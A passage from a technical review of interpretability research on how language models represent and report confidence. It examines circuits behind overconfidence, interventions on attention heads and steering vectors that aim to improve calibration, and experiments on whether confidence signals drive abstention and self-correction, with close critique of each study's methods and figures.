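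They scored the connections between components with edge attribution and integrated gradients, and kept the 3,000 with the highest scores. To test whether a set of high-scoring connections is sufficient, they let the model use only that set. The top 2,000 to 3,000 restored about 70% of the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the share levelled off above 85% as they added more. To test whether the 3,000 connections are necessary, they removed them from the full model and measured how much of the TSLD disappeared.

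They also ablated single components at the last position by replacing each component's output with its output from the corrupted run. The table shows results for two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. For the overlap, it also includes the multiple-choice set MMLU.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the whole model | 527,743 | 693,267 |
| TSLD lost without the top 3,000 (PopQA, NQOpen) | 78.8%, 74.9% | 74.3%, 74.1% |
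| Largest effects of single components | MLP blocks 30, 35 and 26 | Layer 14 head 3, MLP block 27, layer 13 head 18 |
| Components in the top ten on all three question sets | 8 | 7 |
| Heads among them | 1 | 2 |

In Qwen, the circuit consists mostly of MLP blocks from layer 24 onward. Head 5 in layer 24 was the only head to reach the top ten on all three question sets. In Llama, a head had the largest effect of any component on both PopQA and NQOpen.

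Ablating Qwen's ten highest-ranked components together on PopQA lowered the TSLD by about 8.5, while the effects of ablating each one alone add up to 20.3. Many of these components come one after another, so their separate effects overlap.

Several early MLP blocks in Llama had high attribution scores but no effect when Zhao and colleagues ablated them alone. They call these blocks relays that don't drive the behaviour, but the ablation method could also explain the result. It exchanges a block's outputs at the last position between two prompts that differ only in the answer. In the first layers, very little information from the answer has reached that position, so the block writes nearly the same vector in both runs and the exchange changes almost nothing. The block could still do important work at the answer's tokens, which this ablation leaves untouched.

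### Confidence in the model's own answer

The circuit doesn't seem to detect whether an answer is true. Testing Qwen on PopQA, Zhao and colleagues replaced the wrong answer with four alternatives. The true answer lowered the TSLD by 8.50 on average, another correct wording by 8.24, a plausible wrong answer such as "priest" by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase of similar length such as "board game" by 8.68. Attribution also identified similar components each time, including seven to ten of the original top ten. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said rather than in what is true.

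The model assigns a higher probability to the answer it generated than to "priest" or "board game". Its stated confidence in these cases may therefore depend on the answer's probability, which could explain the result without a separate tendency to favor its own answers. A better test would compare the model's first choice with its second most probable answer, because their probabilities would be close but the model would have generated only one of them.

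The conclusion is also limited because Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which seeing the right answer made the model less confident. On other questions, seeing the right answer raised its confidence, and the same attribution method found a different circuit. The two circuits shared none of their ten highest-ranked components. The insensitivity to truth is therefore a finding about this circuit on these questions, and it may not apply to stated confidence in general.

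The overlap across question sets is better evidence for a common mechanism, though all three sets test factual knowledge and use nearly the same prompt to elicit the confidence rating. When Zhao and colleagues reworded that prompt for Qwen, six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA and NQOpen shared nine of their top ten components, all of them MLP blocks.

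Zhao and colleagues also looked for the circuit in Qwen that retrieves the fact itself. Three of its top ten components were also in the top ten of the confidence circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.18). Teplica and colleagues found more overlap between the parts that produce an answer and those that determine P(IK). But Zhao and colleagues studied a stated rating on questions the model got wrong, where stated confidence and P(IK) are especially likely to diverge.

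### The part that heads play

Only attention heads can bring information from the answer to the place where the model states its confidence, so some heads must take part in each of these models. Together, the two studies suggest that heads move information about the answer to the newline and then to the end of the prompt, and that MLP blocks in the later layers do much of the computation that turns it into a high or low rating. Switching off single heads at the last position in Qwen2.5-3B would therefore miss most of the known circuit.

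Rankings of single components also tend to understate how much attention heads contribute. Each layer of Qwen2.5-3B has one MLP block but 16 heads. If a layer's heads contributed equally and together matched its MLP block, each would score a sixteenth as much as the block, and perhaps none would reach the top ten. Ablating all the heads in a layer together would give a fairer comparison. The single ablations also covered only the last position, so they can't detect heads that carry information from the answer to the newline. In Gemma, blocking that earlier step changed about as many outputs as blocking the later one.

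Attention heads may matter more when a model's confidence depends on whether the answer is right. In cases where the right answer raised Qwen's confidence, the highest-ranked components included head 3 in layer 26, head 4 in layer 28 and head 3 in layer 35. This ranking comes only from attribution, and Zhao and colleagues do not report ablating these heads.

The two Llama heads are the best candidates for retrieving a stored confidence signal. They are in layers 13 and 14 of 28, a similar relative depth to where Gemma's final token draws on the newline. But Zhao and colleagues don't report where these heads attend, and nobody has shown that Llama-3.2-3B stores confidence at the newline. One could first repeat the swap experiment in that model, and then block only these two heads from attending to the newline. If the donor's confidence no longer carried over, while blocking other heads in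 the same layers made no difference, these two heads would be helping to carry confidence from the newline to the model's stated answer.

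## Changing head outputs to reduce overconfidence

Once researchers know which components raise a model's stated confidence, they can try to weaken them. Zhao and colleagues tried this on the ten highest-ranked components of each model's overconfidence circuit, most of them MLP blocks. They either replaced each component's output at the last position with its average over prompts containing the right answer (mean ablation), or subtracted $\alpha$ times the average difference in its output between prompts with the wrong answer and prompts with the right one (steering). They used the same interventions for every question.

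| Intervention (Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

An intervention can lower ECE this much without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones, because a constant confidence rating equal to the share of right answers has an ECE of zero.

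An intervention is selective if it lowers confidence on wrong answers without lowering it on right ones. When a model reports its confidence as "yes" or "no", two rates measure this:

$$\text{correction} = \frac{\text{wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no"}}{\text{wrong answers with "yes"}}, \qquad \text{damage} = \frac{\text{right answers changed from "yes" to "no"}}{\text{right answers with "yes"}}$$

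If the two rates are equal, the intervention is merely making the model less confident in general.

The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the confidence rating and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rises with poor calibration and falls when the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Between $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, calibration improved but the Brier score got worse. The answers were already fixed, so the stronger steering almost certainly made the ratings less informative. If 20% of the answers were right, rating every answer 0.2 would also give a Brier score of 0.16.

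### Masking the same heads on every question

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* introduces CoCHI, which switches off attention heads only and aims for selectivity through its choice of heads. It works with token confidence on questions with four options:

1. Sort the model's answers into four classes, by whether they are right and whether token confidence is at least 0.5.
2. Fit causal head gates separately for each class, using the model's own answers as the targets. Each head gets one gate value fitted under pressure towards 0 and another under pressure towards 1.
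3. Collect the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers (both gate values at least 0.5) and those that do not facilitate confident right answers.
4. Rank these heads by the larger of their two gate values, and set the top $k$ to zero on every question.

The main text recommends masking 6 to 8 heads, but the appendix lists 10 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 8 for the other two models. The table compares CoCHI with temperature scaling on LLaMA-3.1-8B and shows the spread between runs. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a fitted constant, so it leaves accuracy unchanged.

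| Question set | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CoCHI | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.009 | 0.601 ± 0.006 | 0.612 ± 0.063 |
| MedMCQA | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.037 ± 0.009 | 0.575 ± 0.030 | 0.577 ± 0.008 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.062 ± 0.011 | 0.052 ± 0.019 | 0.683 ± 0.017 | 0.670 ± 0.004 |
| MedQA | 0.120 ± 0.020 | 0.096 ± 0.017 | 0.736 ± 0.009 | 0.731 ± 0.019 |
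| SciQ | 0.035 ± 0.011 | 0.033 ± 0.001 | 0.879 ± 0.021 | 0.902 ± 0.002 |

CoCHI has the lower ECE on all five datasets, but the gap is often no larger than the spread across runs. On MMLU, accuracy rises by 0.011 with a spread of 0.063, so some runs probably lost several points of accuracy.

Another baseline is inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that shifts a model's activations by a fixed strength to make its answers more truthful. With Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, it nearly matched CoCHI, with an ECE of 0.061 against 0.060. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, it lowered accuracy to 0.375 and raised ECE to 0.377. A strength that suits one model can damage another, so the method's poor results may partly be due to how it was tuned.

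CoCHI chooses heads using very little data, fitting a gate for each of LLaMA's 1,024 heads on at most ten questions per class. In the experiments where Nam and colleagues introduced these gates, a head's role often changed from one random seed to the next. The CoCHI paper does not report how many of the ten masked heads were the same across runs. If they differed, that could explain the wide spread in accuracy.

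The printed formula for fitting the gates also conflicts with the text. The loss subtracts $\lambda$ times the average gate logit, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1, as in the original method, but according to the text, a positive $\lambda$ suppresses unnecessary heads. The conflict doesn't affect the final mask, because steps 3 and 4 treat the two gate values alike. It could affect a separate test that masks only "interfering" heads, because the definition of that group treats the two values differently.

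That definition also differs from the original. CoCHI calls a head interfering if one gate value is low and the other high. Nam and colleagues call such a head irrelevant, and call a head interfering if both values are low. CoCHI ranks heads by the larger value, so the heads that interfere with right answers end up at the bottom of its list. For example, a head with values of 0.05 and 0.02 scores 0.05, while an irrelevant head with values of 0.97 and 0.04 scores 0.97.

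The heads ranked highest for facilitating confident errors may be ones that the model needs for any answer. Masking all of them, and no others, reduced LLaMA's accuracy on MMLU to 0.204, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. If these heads were specific to errors, masking them should not have lowered accuracy.

Masking a random set of heads reduced accuracy to 0.211, which the paper presents as evidence that the choice of heads matters. The paper calls this set "size-matched" but doesn't specify which mask it matches. Masking ten random heads out of 1,024 would be unlikely to reduce accuracy this much, since Nam and colleagues cite several studies in which removing many heads had little effect. Masking every candidate from step 3 gave a similar accuracy of 0.219, so the random set is probably the same size as that much larger mask. If so, the comparison shows only that removing a large number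 of heads severely reduces accuracy.

A fair control would mask ten random heads and repeat the search for the best $k$. CoCHI tried every $k$ from 1 to 20 and kept the one with the lowest ECE, provided accuracy fell by no more than 1%. This procedure might yield a small improvement even with random masks.

The results by class give little sign that the mask acts selectively on the confident errors it was meant to fix. Among wrong answers alone, ECE is the average confidence, and among right answers it is one minus the average confidence. On MMLU, CoCHI reduced ECE by about 0.10 for right answers with low confidence, and by less for confident wrong answers. If the answers stayed the same, the mask raised confidence on the first group more than it lowered confidence on the second. Even these changes could be partly due to chance, because any random disturbance tends to raise confidence that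 started unusually low and lower confidence that started unusually high.

### Rescaling heads when a probe predicts an error

A mask that is the same for every question contains no information about whether a particular answer is right. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to supply that information. The researchers had Qwen3-4B-Instruct solve math problems and fill in fields for its reasoning, its answer, and whether it was confident ("yes" or "no"). The model put "yes" for 97.5% of 5,000 test problems.

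Six fixed tokens separate the answer from the "yes" or "no". At each one, Li and colleagues trained a probe on the residual stream to distinguish wrong answers with "yes" from right answers with "yes", using labels from another 5,000 problems. If $p$ is the probe's estimate that the answer is wrong, they change the output $z_h$ of each head $h$ in the next four layers to

$$z'_h = \big(1 + (g_h - 1)\,s\big)\,z_h, \qquad s = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

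Suppose a head has a coefficient $g_h$ of 0.2. If the probe gives 0.9, the head's output shrinks to 28% of its normal size. If the probe gives 0.4, nothing changes.

The researchers also learn the coefficients from labelled examples. For wrong answers, training pushes the logit gap between "yes" and "no" below a target. For right answers, it penalises shrinking the original gap by more than 30%. In Qwen, the probe reads layer 18 and the intervention covers all 128 heads in layers 19 to 22. In Gemma3-4B, the probe reads layer 16 and the intervention covers 32 heads in layers 17 to 20. The answer is already complete when the intervention is applied, so only the reported confidence can change.

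| Model | Tokens changed | ECE | AUROC | Correction | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.9% | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Last | 11.7% | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | First five | 9.2% | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | None | 26.3% | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma3-4B | Last | 16.9% | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | First five | 23.6% | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

These interventions are selective, since correction is far higher than damage and AUROC rises. The damage still matters because right answers outnumber wrong ones. If 230 of 1,000 answers with "yes" were wrong, changing the last token in Qwen would switch the report to "no" for 189 wrong answers and 83 right ones, so 31% of the new "no" reports would be for right answers. Changing the first five tokens would switch it for 146 wrong answers and 39 right ones, which lowers that share to 21%.

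The effect depended on the token. In Qwen, changing head outputs at any one of the first three tokens corrected at most 0.2% of the wrong "yes" reports. The probe separated the two groups least well at the third token, and intervening there lowered AUROC to 0.382, even though almost no reports changed. In Gemma, intervening at the first five tokens had a much larger effect when Li and colleagues blocked the later layers at those tokens from attending to the problem and the reasoning, leaving only the answer visible. Correction rose from 9.5% to 40.4%, and damage from 0.7% to 6.1%.

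As a baseline, Li and colleagues added a steering vector to the residual stream at the probe's layer, pointing from the average for wrong answers with "yes" to the average for wrong answers with "no". At the last token, it corrected only 0.1% of the wrong "yes" reports in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. The comparison is weak because few answers in Qwen had a "no" from which to estimate the vector, and because they multiplied the normalised vector by at most 8, which may be small relative to the residual stream. The baseline also lacked both the probe and the learned coefficients. Using the probe with the steering vector, or applying the learned coefficients to every answer, would show how much each part contributes.

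### Steering stated confidence towards a predicted accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also use a probe to decide how much to intervene, but they steer the residual stream rather than single heads. They studied 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In one prompt, they asked each model to solve a problem. In a separate prompt, they asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to succeed, without attempting the problem.

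They sampled 50 solutions per problem and trained a probe on the residual stream at the end of the prompt to predict the share of correct solutions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with this share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the stated rating. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost orthogonal.

That figure alone is not very informative. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, as in Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.02. Orthogonal probes can also make the same predictions, for example if two coordinates of the residual stream hold the same value and each probe reads a different one.

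Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets. When all ten directions for stated confidence were removed, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. These results are much better evidence that the model represents the two quantities largely separately.

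They also report that the directions for confidence and accuracy point in opposing directions, with a cosine of −0.63 in one layer, when one prompt asks for both a rating and a solution. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But that prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The request to solve the problem may be enough to change the directions.

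To build a steering vector, they presented each question under eleven wordings, some of which urged the model to be cautious and others to trust itself. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences across questions. This keeps the subject constant, but the resulting vector may represent an instruction to sound confident rather than any evaluation of the problem.

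The intervention first converts the probe's output into a target confidence for each question, then looks up the steering strength that produces this confidence on average. In an earlier test with Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, strengths of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gave average confidence ratings of 29, 45 and 71. If the probe predicted an accuracy of 29%, the procedure would choose a strength near −0.5.

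| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarise this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, which does not match the results for two of the three models. They conclude that overconfidence is a failure to read out knowledge the model already has.

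### Whether the model knew

Whether better calibration supports that conclusion depends on where the information about each answer comes from. In both methods that use a probe, the experimenter uses correctness labels to learn what a signal in the activations means, reads that signal, and writes the result back into the model.

The second step of Miao and Ungar's method would make the model's average ratings follow random targets just as well as they follow the probe's predictions. The low ECE therefore measures how accurate the probe is and how precisely Miao and Ungar can set the rating. They don't report the ECE of the probe's own predictions, which would show whether passing them through the model adds anything.

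When Li and colleagues intervene at the last token, their formula leaves answers with a probe score below 0.5 unchanged. The probe must therefore have flagged every answer that changed, including at least 82.2% of the wrong "yes" reports in Qwen. A program that printed "no" whenever the probe flagged an answer would correct at least as many errors without intervening on the heads. It might also change more correct "yes" reports to "no", because under the head intervention the later layers could still output "yes" for some that the probe flagged by mistake. Comparing how often each method changes correct reports would show whether intervening on the heads improves on using the probe alone, but the paper doesn't include this baseline.

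Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the heads may mainly carry the probe's output. At the second of the six tokens in Qwen, they blocked the layers after the probe from attending to the reasoning and the answer, leaving the problem as the only earlier text visible to those layers. The intervention then corrected 80.6% of the wrong "yes" reports, compared with 0.2% when all the earlier text was visible. The restriction alone corrected 1.0%. The later layers evidently didn't have to attend to the answer again for the intervention to work. However, the residual stream at that token still contained some information about the answer, so the probe score was not their only source of information about it.

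A probe's success, like a high P(IK), could reflect only how difficult the questions are. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness. Given only the questions, each predicted both models' correctness about equally well. If each model had used private information about its own knowledge, it should have had an advantage on its own answers.

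*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from early in a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be right. Across different questions, the hidden states added little to predictions that already accounted for difficulty. But they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain. Li and colleagues could run the same comparison by sampling several solutions to each problem.

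*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes another test, in which the probe reads the activations of a different model given the same question. If either intervention improved calibration just as much with such a probe, the improvement would not depend on anything particular to the model being corrected. In Li and colleagues' intervention, the second model would also have to read the solution, because their probe acts after the answer is complete. Miao and Ungar's intervention could be tested with an even simpler control, a classifier that sees only the text of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that such a classifier did slightly better than their probe on trivia.

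Even if the probe reads private information, the intervention adds a connection that the original model lacked or barely used. Qwen's own reports had an AUROC of 0.665, which the probe helped raise to 0.903. This suggests that the activations contained information about errors that was largely absent from the reports. The experiment shows only that a trained probe can extract this information and that the researchers can make the report depend on it, so it doesn't establish that the model had knowledge it failed to express.

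Improving AUROC with an intervention that is the same for every answer would be better evidence that the model can use such information itself, because the intervention would supply no information about the particular answer. CoCHI applies the same intervention to every answer, but the paper reports no AUROC. Li and colleagues could run this test by setting $s$ to 1 for every answer. If AUROC still rose well above 0.665, the rescaled heads would be helping the model use information it already had.

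## Whether confidence signals control abstention and error correction

An internal confidence signal controls a model's behaviour if changing the signal changes whether the model answers, abstains or revises. Reporting confidence is a separate ability. A model could rate its answers accurately and still answer every question, or it could decline exactly the questions it would get wrong while always reporting 90% confidence. Rescaling heads when a probe predicts an error changes only the report on a finished answer, so it does not show whether confidence affects what a model does.

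The main experiments on this question let the model abstain or correct itself. They intervene on the residual stream or the text, and none targets specific attention heads.

### Predicting abstention from confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a four-phase study. Kumaran and colleagues first had models answer 1,000 four-option questions without the option to abstain, and recorded their token confidence and stated confidence. In the second phase, they added a fifth option that let the models abstain. In the third, they steered one model, and in the fourth, they told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

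Confidence from the first phase can't reflect the option to abstain, because that option didn't exist yet. The researchers used it to predict abstention in the second phase:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D d)$$

Here $C$ is the token confidence after calibration, $d$ is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Setting the probability to one half gives the model's implicit threshold. The equation fitted for the fourth phase is similar but includes the threshold in the prompt. The last column of the table gives the instructed threshold at which a model with a confidence of 80% abstains half the time. This would be 80% for a model that followed the instruction exactly.

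| Model | Abstention, no instructed threshold | Implicit threshold | Instructed threshold for 50% abstention at a confidence of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

The 77% threshold for GPT-4o is doubtful. Kumaran and colleagues' coefficients for a model with confidence as the only predictor give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Adding question difficulty, which had little effect, should not raise it to 77%.

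In GPT-4o, the effect of confidence on abstention was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, question wording, or how easily relevant text could be retrieved from Wikipedia. But confidence was far from a complete explanation. Its pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.106, on a scale where 0 means predicting no better than the overall abstention rate alone and 1 means perfect prediction.

Instructed thresholds also changed behaviour. With the original wording, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Adding token confidence as a predictor alongside the instructed threshold raised the pseudo-$R^2$ from 0.105 to 0.241 in GPT-4o, but only from 0.342 to 0.368 in Gemma. Gemma's choices therefore depended much more on the threshold in the prompt than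 on its token confidence. A test of control requires changing confidence itself, which neither of these phases did.

### Steering the choice to abstain

For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a vector to the whole residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They built the vector from 50 trials that the model had answered correctly, 25 with a high margin and 25 with a low margin. The margin is the probability of the best real option minus that of the abstain option. They tested the vector on 500 other questions and averaged the results over layers 30 to 40.

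| | Strongest steering towards low confidence | Strongest steering towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 33.5% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. Opposite steering vectors had opposite effects, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain them. However, the steered model was compared only with the unsteered model. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how easily any disturbance changes whether the model abstains.

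The model answered 19.8% of all questions correctly when steered furthest towards low confidence and 49.9% when steered furthest towards high confidence. Between these extremes, coverage rose by 59.5 points and correct answers by about 30 points. If the model's other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 51% of the additional questions, compared with 59% of those it answered even when steered towards low confidence. Steering greatly changed how many questions the model answered, but it was only slightly more likely to be wrong on the questions it stopped answering than on those it kept answering.

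### Confidence or a preference for the abstain option

Steering could have lowered the model's confidence in its answer, or it could have made the abstain option more attractive at the same level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the intermediate variables it might pass through. They used two such variables. If $C_1$ to $C_4$ are the probabilities of the real options, $C_5$ that of the abstain option, and $\Delta$ the change from the unsteered run, then the confidence shift is

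$$M_1 = \Delta \max_{i \le 4} C_i - \Delta C_5$$

The policy shift $M_2$ is the change in the predicted probability of abstaining for a given value of $\max C_i$.

The researchers multiplied the effect of steering on each variable by that variable's effect on the log-odds of abstaining. The product was −0.55 for $M_1$, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82, and −0.22 for $M_2$, or 26.2%. A direct effect of −0.32 remained, which is another 39%, so the shares add up to about 132%. The researchers attribute this to the logistic scale, on which the parts need not add up to the whole. The 67.1% is therefore useful only for comparison with the 26.2%.

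A more serious problem is that $M_1$ nearly contains the outcome. The model picks the option with the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when $C_5$ exceeds the other four. Any intervention that makes it abstain must reduce the gap between $\max C_i$ and $C_5$, whether or not it affects confidence in the answer.

Suppose the best real option has a probability of 0.40, the abstain option 0.25, and the other three options 0.35 together. An intervention doubles the weight of the abstain option and leaves the other weights unchanged. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the best real option has 0.32 and the abstain option 0.40. The model now abstains, and $M_1$ is −0.08 − 0.15 = −0.23. The analysis would count this as a loss of confidence, although the intervention changed only the preference for abstaining.

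Dividing the best option's probability by the total for the real options avoids the problem. In the example, this gives 0.40/0.75 before the intervention and 0.32/0.60 after it, which are both 0.53. Kumaran and colleagues use this rescaling when they compare the first two phases, and could apply it to the steered runs. They could also add the vector when there is no abstain option and check whether token confidence falls.

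These checks are more important because the vector could partly represent "choose option 5". The abstain option had an average probability of 0.27 in the low-margin trials, against 0.12 in the high-margin trials. The experiment is good evidence that a direction in the residual stream controls abstention, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents confidence in the answer. Removing the direction from ordinary runs, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their unknown-entity direction, would also show whether abstention depends on it.

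### Commitment and correctness

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even when the prediction already included token confidence. Yet it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran measured this mismatch directly, using the later decision to give an answer to a user or withhold it:

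$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across eight models and several question sets, prompts and rating formats, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and not distinguishable from zero for token confidence.

A gap of this kind arises whenever a noisy signal controls a choice, because the signal can fully determine when a model abstains and still be a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. Suppose four answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model withholds any answer below 0.5. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers at 0.9 and 0.4 are right and the other two are wrong, confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.75.

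Kumaran recognises this explanation and tries to rule it out by removing from stated confidence whatever token confidence can predict. In the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component for commitment, because pure noise should predict neither outcome. But the hypothesis under test assumes that the model abstains by comparing its noisy estimate with a threshold. The noise would then affect the decision too, so the remainder would predict abstention but not correctness even without a separate component. The result does show that the remainder adds little information about whether the answer is correct, but it can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken belief that the answer is right.

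The steering experiment in Gemma 4 31B is more informative about control. At the token right after the answer, where earlier work located a stored confidence signal, Kumaran calculated one vector for stated confidence, $w_V$, and one for token confidence, $w_T$. Each is the difference between the average residual streams of 100 high-rated and 100 low-rated trials. To isolate what is specific to stated confidence, Kumaran subtracted the part of $w_V$ that points along $w_T$:

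$$w_{V,\text{orth}} = w_V - (w_V \cdot \hat w_T)\,\hat w_T$$

where $\hat w_T$ is $w_T$ scaled to length one. The cosine similarity between the two original vectors was 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40, so this removes only 12% to 23% of the squared length of $w_V$. Kumaran then added the result to the residual stream at the last token of the later prompt, at 12% of the stream's length.

On 200 held-out questions, steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model withheld only about 15% of answers without steering. The part of $w_T$ orthogonal to $w_V$ also affected whether the model withheld an answer, so abstention responds to more than one direction linked to confidence.

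These vectors come from runs with no abstain option, so they can't simply encode the probability of choosing one, which is a clear improvement over the earlier steering experiment. They could still represent something that only accompanies confidence, such as familiarity, and $w_{V,\text{orth}}$ may depend on token confidence even though it is orthogonal to $w_T$. The vector is also inserted at a different position from where Kumaran measured it, so the experiment doesn't show that this signal normally reaches the model's abstention decision. The method was unsuitable for Gemma 3 27B, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 in the relevant layer.

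### Detecting and correcting errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) extends the question from abstention to error correction. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer correct or incorrect ("Y" or "N"), and then gave a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always output its most probable token, so random resampling can't explain the improvement.

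The model usually confirmed its own answers, including 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected and 27% of those it confirmed. Of every 100 wrong answers, it changed about 31 after rejecting them and 18 after confirming them. Rejection strongly predicts revision, but more than a third of these revisions happened without it. Only about 28% to 40% of the changes produced a right answer.

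Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (an AUROC of 0.481), while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.737. A probe on the residual stream at the newline after the answer reached 0.958. The paper interprets this as a second evaluation, separate from the process that generated the answer. It argues that token probability can't reveal an error because it is always highest for the chosen answer. This argument is too strong, because the most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3, which gives the model good reason to reject it. The AUROC of 0.481 is better evidence for a separate evaluation, although Kim and Kang's results suggest that token probabilities measured under the verification prompt might have predicted rejection better.

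The causal test used activation patching on the residual stream. The researchers corrupted the information about the answer, which impaired error detection. Error detection recovered when they restored the original vector at the newline. Joint ablations showed that the newline and the last token of the answer share the signal. Probes could also read the signal at later positions that had no causal effect. Restoring the newline's vector is thus sufficient to recover error detection, but, as in the patching experiment on stated confidence, it may also restore information other than an evaluation of the answer.

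There is much less evidence that the signal controls whether a correction succeeds. Among wrong answers that the model changed, the probe only weakly predicted which second answers would be right, with an AUROC of 0.614 compared with 0.475 for the behavioural measures. The patching experiment tested error detection rather than the quality of the new answer.

### Doubt inserted into the text

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) reports a more negative result for models that must notice errors while still reasoning. Four models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved math problems step by step. After each step they wrote two percentages, one for their confidence in that step and one for whether the solution was still on track.

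Theron kept problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to locate the first wrong step in each failed attempt. On a separate benchmark, Claude found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions. The final set contained 2,017 solutions with an error.

At the first wrong step, average on-track confidence ranged from 95.1% to 99.9% across models. For Llama-3.1-8B, confidence fell by at least 10 points in 8.7% of cases, compared with 4.1% at matching correct steps. For the other models, it fell that much in at most 1.6% of cases. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated wrong steps from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561.

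The intervention changed only the text. At the first wrong step, Theron either left both percentages as the model had written them, set them to a high, middle or low value, or used a verbal cue as a positive control. The model then continued under a prompt that either did or didn't ask it to rethink. Theron made the same changes at correct steps for comparison, for a total of 27,568 continuations.

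Inserting a stated confidence of 10% instead of 95% after a wrong step raised the model's correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. With a request to rethink, the rate reached up to 38.5%. But inserting the low confidence after correct steps lowered accuracy by up to 22.8 points.

Whether such an intervention helps therefore depends on how accurately something else finds the errors. If it raises success by $g$ at wrong steps and lowers it by $l$ at correct ones, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong must exceed

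$$\frac{l}{g+l}$$

The flags would have to be right just over half the time with the largest reported gain and loss, which may come from different models, and 86% of the time with the smallest gain and the largest loss. The models' own percentages fall far short of providing such flags.

These results show that written doubt affects later reasoning, but the models might respond to "10%" as they would to a user's comment that a step looks wrong, which doesn't require an internal confidence signal. The near-chance AUROC applies only to the written percentages, which were almost always close to 100. A probe on the activations at the same steps might still detect the errors.

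### Comparing the positive and negative results

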